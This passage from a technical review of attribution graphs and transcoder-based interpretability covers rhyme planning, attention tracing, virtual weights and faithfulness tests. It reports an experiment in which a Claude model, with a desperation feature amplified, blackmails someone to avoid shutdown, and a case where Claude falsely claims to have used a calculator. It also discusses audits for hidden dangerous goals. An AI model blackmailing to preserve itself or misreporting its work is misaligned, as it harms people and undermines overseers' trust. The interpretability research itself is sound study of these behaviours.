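Most of the replications used much smaller models than Claude, and the review concedes that the behaviours they studied were often less exciting. One examined how Llama 3.2 1B reads ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". "The file" could be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". The graphs highlighted features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence, and intervening on these features changed how the model continued.

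The rhyming results are less tidy. To rhyme with "bent", models used a feature for that exact ending, along with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The review leaves open whether the models combine several rough rules or the transcoder has split one mechanism into several features.

A similar question came up when researchers tried the method on a known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small usually completes the date with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a CLT with about 590,000 features to the same task.

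The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt, took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers, and tested them on about 100 starting years. The top feature for the answer "18" promotes endings above 12, especially those above 60. Its effect doesn't clearly depend on the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature has an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, when it promotes endings between 10 and about 30. The review also mentions a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task.

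Goodfire sees the result as support for the method because the CLT produced relevant, readable features without anyone specifying what to look for. But unlike the neurons, the two features just described are rules of thumb that help with the 1711 prompt, and neither compares two numbers in general. The second would not appear in a graph for 1790. The researchers also hand-picked features with especially clear or interesting interpretations, so their examples don't show what share of the graph is readable.

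The most systematic follow-up is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which looks for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of its two authors, Emmanuel Ameisen, also worked on the original graphs. In the study, a model counts as planning only if it has a representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the text leading up to it (backward planning).

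In the simplest task, a model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", it has to anticipate the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got over 80% of the "an" cases right. Its graphs contained features for "accountant" that led to "an". Switching off such features made correct "an" answers less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely.

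Only a small share of the influence on the answer came through the planning features, even when the model was right. The study suggests that much of the rest came from features that recognise the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an". These features form "boring" circuits in the sense used above, and the result is some of the first evidence of how much of a graph such circuits can take up.

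The results for poems were weaker than those for Claude. The largest model completed about 60% of 985 opening lines with a perfect rhyme. The graphs suggest that little happens in the larger models until near the end of the second line, when they copy information about the rhyme from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another poem, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning.

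To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the replacement. They had the model finish both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared the line for that rhyme, it should have done better on the version written with the replacement, but it did about equally well on both.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan more than these models, but the study's tests were also stricter. In the Claude paper, the 70% success rate applies to the last word of the line, and the evidence that the model writes towards this word comes from a few examples. Running the Qwen test on Claude would help distinguish between these explanations.

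### Reading graphs automatically

Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. At that speed, reading graphs for thousands of prompts by hand would be impractical. Lindsey and colleagues also say the graphs led them to mechanisms they would not have guessed, although they call this a subjective judgement and did not write down their guesses beforehand.

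*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a way to automate the grouping of features. A language model writes a few variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules group features by where they are active across these. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph seems at first to respond to "is". In the other prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules label it as promoting "capital".

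For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-labelled version used 21 features and scored 0.70 and 0.30, respectively. The automatic version covers more of the computation but uses more than twenty times as many features.

Birardi and Paulo then tested whether they could use the groups to change the model's answer. For prompts about cities in the 49 other states, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the original state's features and amplifying those of Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the hand-made Texas groups. It never worked with random features, and it worked for at most 6 states with features chosen only for their high influence on the output, so the labels add information beyond a feature's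 influence.

The method did less well on some other kinds of question:

| Question | Pairs tested | Successful swaps | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

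These are best-case figures, because for each pair the researchers tried seven combinations of feature groups and searched for a strength that worked. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the comparison is still fair. All four tasks require the model to combine two facts in a short prompt, which suits attribution graphs well. Automation can save readers time on such prompts, but it can't label what the transcoder failed to learn.

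The Qwen and Gemma studies measured how often an intervention or a rhyme succeeded, not how often a graph gives satisfying insight, so their results do not change the estimate that graphs do so for about a quarter of prompts.

### What a clean result would be worth

A good case study can show that a mechanism exists. If activating "green" at the line break changes how the line ends, the model has some way of carrying a planned word forward, and failures on other prompts don't change that. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that the mechanisms they found exist in the specific examples they studied, and they say those examples probably involve other mechanisms they did not see.

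Showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder. When asked for the cosine of 23423, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. But the researchers say they can't rule out a computation their method missed, such as a bias towards digits that are common in cosines.

This problem affects any audit for dangerous behaviour that finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method would quite probably miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. A clean result could therefore add little support to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

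Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would discover such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance from 10% to about 7.7%. If the audit could discover the goal 90% of the time, a clean result would lower it to about 1.1%. (The real detection rate is unknown, and the quarter of prompts that gave insight is not an estimate of it.)

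Repeating the weaker audit on more prompts helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success, because the attempts share a transcoder. If the transcoder has no feature for the goal, the goal will be missing from the labelled part of every graph. If the attempts were independent, ten clean audits would lower the probability to about 0.6%.

Researchers can measure the detection rate only on models whose hidden goals someone else knows. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of this work, suggested testing circuit tracing this way, with hard auditing games.

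## What the graphs omit without showing an error

Besides what ends up in error nodes, attribution graphs leave out three things whose absence doesn't lower the graphs' scores: why attention heads attended where they did, which inactive features mattered, and what the model does on other prompts.

### Where attention hides the answer

With the attention patterns frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions, but not which heads moved it or why.

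Ameisen and colleagues saw a mild case of this in one of their acronym graphs. The model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but in the graph the word "National" had almost no influence on that completion. They suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where heads attend.

They also found prompts for which the omission made their graphs "essentially useless". One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph correctly shows strong edges from features for "Sally" at the first mention to features that promote "Sally" at the end, but any reader could have guessed that the model copied the name from earlier in the text. The graph doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" and not "visiting" or "sad", which is the interesting question.

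Researchers had answered that question for small models years earlier. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards from this work.

A reader can guess the mechanism behind induction, but a multiple-choice question is harder. The researchers asked Claude in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude answered "B". In the graph, a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" promotes the answer "B", but nothing shows how the model determined that 1945 was correct. A graph like this would fit both a model that has stored the date and one that always selects the middle option.

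The researchers searched manually and found three features that are active on the correct option of such questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer. They seem to work by drawing attention to the correct option, so their main effect has no edge in the graph.

The usual checks don't reveal the problem. The replacement score counts the influence of the token "B" as fully traced. The perturbation experiments in the same study kept the attention patterns at their original values, so they couldn't show what a feature does by changing attention.

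### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic published a partial remedy in July 2025. It relies on how a head calculates its attention pattern. Let *x* be the residual stream at the current position (the query side) and *y* the stream at an earlier position (the key side). The head gives the earlier position a score:

score = *x* · *W y*

where *W* is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. A function called softmax then turns the scores of all positions into weights that add up to one.

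The score is linear in *x* and linear in *y*. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to split it into contributions from pairs of features. If sparse autoencoder features with directions *f* describe both streams, then

score = sum over pairs of *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*f*ᵢ · *W f*ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i* at the current position and *b*ⱼ is the activity of feature *j* at the earlier one. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

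They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because information can pass through a chain of heads on its way from one feature to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and at each layer a route can go through any one of them or bypass them all. Across five attention layers, that gives 13⁵ routes, or about 370,000.

Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge can involve several heads but no chains of heads. But they gave up the main advantage of transcoders, because influence through an MLP is no longer linear in these graphs and an edge may describe only the prompt in question. They had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer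 until error nodes dominated the results.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new method found two steps. In the first, features for first names at "Sally" matched features for titles at "Aunt", the word before it, so heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" and marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. In the second, at the later "Aunt", the heads that copied the name responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

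To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what the copying heads read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this result, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. They left open how the model would choose between two aunts in the same text, though the choice probably depends on word order.

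For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to the "correct answer" features to some extent on any prompt, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. This fills in the step that the first graph skipped, but it doesn't explain where the "correct answer" features came from. These features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question, and the trace stopped there.

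Another of their examples shows how much can depend on the choice of head. Asked yes or no, "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude answers "Yes". With "red" in place of "yellow", it answers "No". In both graphs, features at "banana" feed into the feature that determines the answer, which represents plausible properties in the yellow case and discordant statements in the red case. The features at "banana" differ a little between the prompts, but the differences don't explain the opposite answers.

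The difference was in the heads that carried the edges. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit and another set when it didn't, and the two sets turned the same kind of information into different answers. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' input was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

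These examples show that frozen attention sometimes hides the central step and that researchers can sometimes recover it. They don't show how often, since Kamath and colleagues present a few chosen cases and give no success rate.

The method explains a head's attention scores but not how softmax turns them into the weights the model uses. Suppose that one name has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 0. Softmax gives the name a weight of about 95%. If a second name with a score of 3 appears, the weight of the first falls to about 49%, although none of its feature pairs has changed. To explain why a head attended to one position, a researcher may therefore have to explain why it didn't attend to the others. The feature pairs for those positions are available, but so far people have to search them by hand.

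Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal with this competition directly using ACC++, a method that needs no transcoders or autoencoders. It splits a head's matrix *W* into pairs of directions and calculates how much each earlier head or MLP writes along each of them. It then removes the most important of these contributions, recalculating the full softmax each time, until the head no longer attends to the chosen position. The removed contributions are the causes of the attention, and the method traces the heads that made them in the same way.

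Franco and colleagues then asked a language model to describe each contribution from texts in which that contribution was strong. They counted a description as successful if a judge accepted it significantly more often for those texts than for random ones. On sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, this worked for 63% of contributions in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is easy to pass because a description only has to do better than chance, yet most contributions in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, failed it. ACC++ finds causes for attention that the original graphs lack, but many of those causes still have no usable label.

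### How complete is a "complete replacement model"?

Another approach replaces the attention layers too, as transcoders replace the MLPs. One reason is that a single head may be as hard to interpret as a single neuron. If several heads share a job, and each head contributes to several jobs, no head's attention pattern makes sense by itself. Researchers call this attention superposition.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic's 18-layer research model spreads features across attention heads. They trained features that could move information through any mixture of a layer's heads, and compared them with features that each had to use one head. With the one-head features, two to four times as many had to be active at once to reach the same error. The researchers also tried to learn features for the attention scores themselves. About a thousand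 features for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all of the result, and adding more hardly improved it. They wrote that the main unsolved question is why models attend where they do.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, has built a replacement for attention layers called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). The team trains thousands of small attention units to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Each unit writes in only one direction, and only a few are active on any token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 active per token.

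Some units correspond closely to known behaviours, such as induction. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", and it draws almost equally on two of the original heads. About a quarter of the units are spread over several heads in this way. In an automatic test of how well people might understand them, the units did about as well as sparse autoencoder features, winning six of 24 comparisons, losing three and tying 15.

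The units show what attention moves much more clearly than why it moves it. Ideally, He and colleagues would also have used a single direction for the matching between positions, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the number of dimensions. They kept as many dimensions as the original heads have, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and let groups of units share matching weights. To find out why a unit attended to a position, a researcher still has to break its score down into pairs of features.

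OpenMOSS combined these units with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (April 2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that visitors to Neuronpedia could use these models to draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that attention units have their own nodes in these graphs. Selecting a node shows the features, and the pairs of features, that contributed most to that unit's attention.

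"Complete" here means that both main kinds of layer have a readable substitute, not that the substitutes reproduce everything the model does. Neuronpedia's announcement gives no replacement or completeness scores. A Lorsa layer only approximates the original attention layer, so a graph that matches the model's output needs error terms for attention as well as for the MLPs. Kamath and colleagues had trouble with accumulating errors when they added features for attention, which is a reason to expect these terms to matter, though they were not using Lorsa.

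A better graph could get a worse score. When researchers freeze attention, the graph uses its exact values, so attention adds no error to the score. If they instead replace attention with units that are 90% accurate, the remaining 10% counts as error, even though the graph now explains attention. Comparing the scores of the two kinds of graph would therefore be misleading.

### Training a model to attend to less

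Instead of finding a better description of a model's attention, researchers can change the model so that there is less to describe. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued the training of existing models with a gate on every link between two positions in every head. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the model's prediction loss stays below a set limit:

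minimise (expected number of open links), subject to loss ≤ *τ*

The procedure puts more weight on prediction if the loss rises above *τ* and more on closing gates if it falls below. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links remained open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. When GPT-2 copied a string of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. On a set of standard tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions.

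Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 to find which parts of attention carried each edge of an attribution graph. Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to cover 90% of the effect. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed links have no effect and can be skipped.

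For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The researchers could then examine what drove those five heads, and they found features for "opposite" and "large" on the key side. This fits what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in Claude.

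The gain is large, but the explanation applies to the retrained model. Two models with nearly the same loss can use different mechanisms, and this training rewards the model for using a mechanism with fewer links. The sparse circuit is therefore only a hypothesis about how the original GPT-2 completes the sentence. This objection would not apply if developers deployed the sparse model itself, but nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier model. Training the transcoders for OLMo-7B already required too much compute, so the figure of 16.1 comes from a model with 124 million parameters.

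### Features that stayed off

An attribution graph includes attention as a frozen part of its edges, but it omits inactive features and everything that kept them inactive.

Familiar names suppress Claude's "can't answer" features, but the invented name Michael Batkin doesn't. If one of these features normally receives an input of +5 and the features for Michael Jordan contribute −8, the total is −3 and the feature is off. Graphs include only active features, so the graph for the question about Jordan's sport has no node for this feature and therefore no edge for the −8. The graph can show in detail why the model said "basketball" and not "football", but it doesn't show why the model answered at all.

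Leaving out inactive features doesn't lower either graph score, because both are calculated over active nodes. But those missing features may explain a hallucination. If Claude makes up which sport someone plays when it knows nothing about them, a reader would want to know what switched off the features that should have stopped it.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand and calculate its inputs as usual, but they first have to know which one to add. On an average token, more than 99.999% of the features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku are off, and nearly all of these are irrelevant, like a feature for Portuguese recipes in the question about Jordan.

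Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name, such as Michael Jordan, and one with an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin. They considered only features that were active in at least one prompt of a pair. The comparison revealed "can't answer" features that were active for Batkin but not for Jordan, so the familiar name might have suppressed them. The researchers expect to need such comparisons for many future circuits.

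The method depends on a good second prompt, and choosing one requires some idea of what the model might have done instead. This removes part of the appeal of attribution graphs, which researchers can explore without a hypothesis. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model has a certain safeguard or hidden behaviour is unlikely to write the prompt that would switch it on.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that removes active features one at a time and records which inactive features switch on. The Haiku transcoder has roughly 2,350 active features on a ten-token prompt, so removing each one in turn looks feasible. But if two features can each keep a third inactive on their own, removing either one leaves the third inactive. The search would miss this suppression for the same reason that ordinary circuit searches miss backup heads.

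### From one prompt to all prompts

A graph describes one prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the circuit even when the task stays the same. When Franco and colleagues traced many sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, the circuits fell into distinct groups. The groups depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on small changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed language-specific information between them.

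Features can also be too narrow to reveal what different prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of them, and the features of larger transcoders seemed to be even narrower. Twelve graphs could therefore show twelve different sets of nodes for what a person would call the same step.

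An account that covers every prompt would need weights that don't depend on the prompt. Transcoders provide one kind, the virtual weight *V*(*s*, *t*), which measures how well what a feature *s* writes matches what a later feature *t* reads at the same position.

Most of these weights mean nothing, however, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Suppose that the stream has 4,096 dimensions and that features are unit vectors pointing in random directions. The typical weight between two unrelated features is then about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. But among 30 million features, about 20,000 would have a weight above 0.05 with any given feature by chance, and a real connection of that size would be lost among them. Learned features aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a long list of strong connections can be mostly accidental.

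Researchers call accidental connections between features interference weights. These weights do no harm if the two features they connect are never active together. For example, a feature for chess openings might have a large weight to a feature for Welsh place names, but the weight won't affect the output unless some text activates both.

A natural way to remove interference is to use data on which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by the average activity of the source, giving more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

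TWERA(*s*, *t*) = *V*(*s*, *t*) × mean(*a*ₛ *a*ₜ) ÷ mean(*a*ₜ)

For a feature that promotes names of games, many more of the top-ranked connections made sense when they were ranked by target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) than by raw weights. A related feature for the sport ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated concepts dropped out.

Some invented numbers show both the use and the weakness of this measure:

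| Connection | Virtual weight | Average source activity | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, never active together | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Real, *s* helps activate *t* | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Very weak, but often active together | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| Real, *s* always switches *t* off | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The measure correctly removes the accidental connection, but it also ranks a very weak weight almost as high as a real one, only because the two features often occur together. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this in their transcoder.

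The last row is a more serious problem. The more reliably *s* prevents *t* from activating, the less often the two are active together. If *s* always prevents it, their TWERA is zero, and the suppression looks the same as interference. The connection from a familiar name to the "can't answer" features is of this type, so a filter based on co-occurrence would tend to delete it from a map of the whole model, just as the graph for one prompt omits it. To distinguish suppression from interference, a researcher has to remove *s* on prompts where it is active and check whether *t* switches on.

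Virtual weights also leave out attention. Adding a separate weight for every head would help only if researchers could say when each head attends.

### Addition, where a general circuit was readable

Virtual weights have worked most clearly on small sums. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: *a*+*b*=" with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one square per prompt. A feature for sums near 50 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a first number ending in 6 appears as evenly spaced stripes. For this range of problems, the plot describes the feature completely.

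The first example is the graph for 36 + 59. In one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. In a parallel path, other features combine the rough sizes of the two numbers into an estimate of the sum, such as "around 92". The last digit and the estimate together single out 95.

The results of interventions were mostly consistent with this. Suppressing the features for the 6 disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate largely intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths are clearly separate, but the arithmetic after an intervention is less predictable than the first result suggests.

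To get from this sum to addition in general, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections now made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed features for particular combinations, and these feed features for the sum. For instance, the feature "say a number ending in 5" receives input from the features "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition, and the researchers published an interactive map of their connections.

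The map describes a collection of rules of thumb. Some features give the last digit, others give a rough size, and hardly any represent the full answer until the last few layers. Together they form a real circuit for a whole task, which goes well beyond what a graph for one sum could establish.

Addition was unusually easy because its domain is small enough to test every case and each feature can be described exactly within it. Limiting the map to features active on sums also removes most interference without using co-occurrence between individual pairs of features, so a feature that always suppresses another can stay in the map as long as both are active on some sums. Most behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusing harmful requests, have no complete list of cases to test.

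Even here, the virtual weights cover only part of the computation, because attention has to bring both numbers to the equals sign before the combinations can form. In a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found attention units that do this. For "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three similar units do the same for the second number. Nobody has yet joined the moving and combining steps into one account of addition in a single model.

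### Later work on weights

Outside arithmetic, progress with general weights has been slower. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with a feature for harmful requests, whose strongest inputs included features for many specific kinds of harm. But they found most connections across the whole model hard to understand.

A case study in *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" with the strongest weights of the features involved. Two strong connections from earlier features appear in both. One of those earlier features, in layer 18, has its strongest token weights for "All", "all" and "ALL", and these tokens do activate it. A later feature, in layer 20, has its strongest token weights for "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are essentially random and don't activate it. It instead gets its input from the layer 18 feature, through an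 extremely strong weight. A reader who looked only at token weights would understand the layer 18 feature but be misled about the layer 20 feature.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026) tested whether a feature's connections can improve its label. They asked a Claude model the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to stand for "green". Both were active on the same word and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The features that these two feed into, ranked by TWERA, explained the difference. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second leads to features for web colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

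They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. In the scores below, 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average:

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
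| Texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it had only the usual texts, so the standard way of labelling features did poorly here. Information about later features helped more than information about tokens, but even the best score was closer to guessing than to perfect. The sample was also small, at ten groups, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

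They applied the same idea to a test in which an AI system can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of several features related to desperation fed into features that suggested acting on desperation. The others fed into features for discussing it, a difference that a list of labels would have hidden. Strengthening that one feature led the model to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

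## Controlled tests: do the graphs show the model's own steps?

The connections that separated Claude's two "green" features run between transcoder features, and a transcoder can closely reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers without computing them the same way. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model computes its answer by the same steps as the original. An attribution graph shows the replacement model's steps, so it explains the original model only to the extent that their steps match.

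### Why perfect reconstruction wouldn't be proof

Different procedures can give the same result. To sort a list of numbers, one program might keep swapping neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, while another might split the list in half, sort each half and merge them. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which program produced them.

This problem would remain even if a transcoder's error were zero. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data might still have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's, and would then make large errors on unusual inputs. Even a CLT that made no errors on any input could reach the right outputs by different steps from the model's.

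The training gives some protection, because a CLT has to match the MLP output at every layer and not just the final answer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same contents in memory after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. But a CLT can match each layer's output without computing it from the previous layer's results, because its early features can write directly to late layers.

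### Changing features in real models

Researchers can test a graph's faithfulness by changing something in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off the features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, counted over all paths, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity alone.

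They then tested pairs of features. For each pair, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with how much the later feature changed when they switched off the earlier one in the original model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked the pairs in the same order as the measured effects, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

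This is good evidence that the graphs usually pick out connections that matter. It is weaker evidence about what those connections do, because the test ignored the signs of the effects. A graph that showed one feature strengthening another would pass even if the first weakened the second. A rank correlation also doesn't test whether the predicted effects have the right size.

Some of the agreement is also automatic, as in the Dallas experiments, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. If they didn't, they would count some effects twice. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3 may produce its output partly in response to what layer 2 wrote. If the researchers added the feature's vectors at both layers without holding the outputs fixed, layer 3 would respond to the change at layer 2 and also receive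 the vector meant to represent that response.

Holding the outputs fixed prevents that response. But a later feature within the fixed range then receives only what the changed feature writes. The edge in the graph comes from the same vectors, so it has to agree with what the later feature receives.

For example, suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. If researchers suppress A, the drop in B comes "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so the informative test is whether C and the word then respond as the graph predicts. In the test with the correlation of 0.72, the MLP outputs stayed fixed for two layers beyond the layer where the changed feature reads its input, so some of the agreement between features in nearby layers came from the setup.

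A stricter test compares the whole internal state of the original model with that of the local replacement model behind the graph. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token in both models, let them continue running, subtracted the activity of an unchanged run, and compared the resulting differences. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test covers only the rest of the computation.

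One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two effects of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give the same error, because the squared difference between them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either. So the effects probably differ mostly in direction rather than size.

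The agreement gets much worse over later layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the local model keeps dividing by the original number even when a change makes the residual stream longer.

Larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. A dictionary can therefore leave less in error nodes and still predict the effects of an intervention less accurately.

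Interventions in the case studies usually worked as the graphs predicted, but they were an easier test than the controlled ones. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. They also typically tried several layers for the intervention and used the one with the largest effect. A graph makes much finer predictions, about every feature's effect on every other feature. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with a lot of room for improvement.

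Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but it then built up slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. This test therefore doesn't clearly show that either type is better.

### How a per-layer transcoder can mislead

Nobody fully knows the steps a real language model takes, so a disagreement is hard to interpret. Some researchers have therefore built small networks whose steps they know and checked how a transcoder represents them.

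Olah's network has a single layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It uses two neurons per input:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one data point many times in the data, with its first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. When this point made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detected the point and produced all three outputs at once.

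The network itself does not treat that point specially. It handles the three inputs separately, with one active neuron for each. The transcoder does the same job with one active feature instead of three, which lowers its sparsity penalty. In Olah's experiments, such features appeared when the data point was repeated often and the pressure for sparsity was strong. A researcher who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network, rather than the transcoder, had memorised the point.

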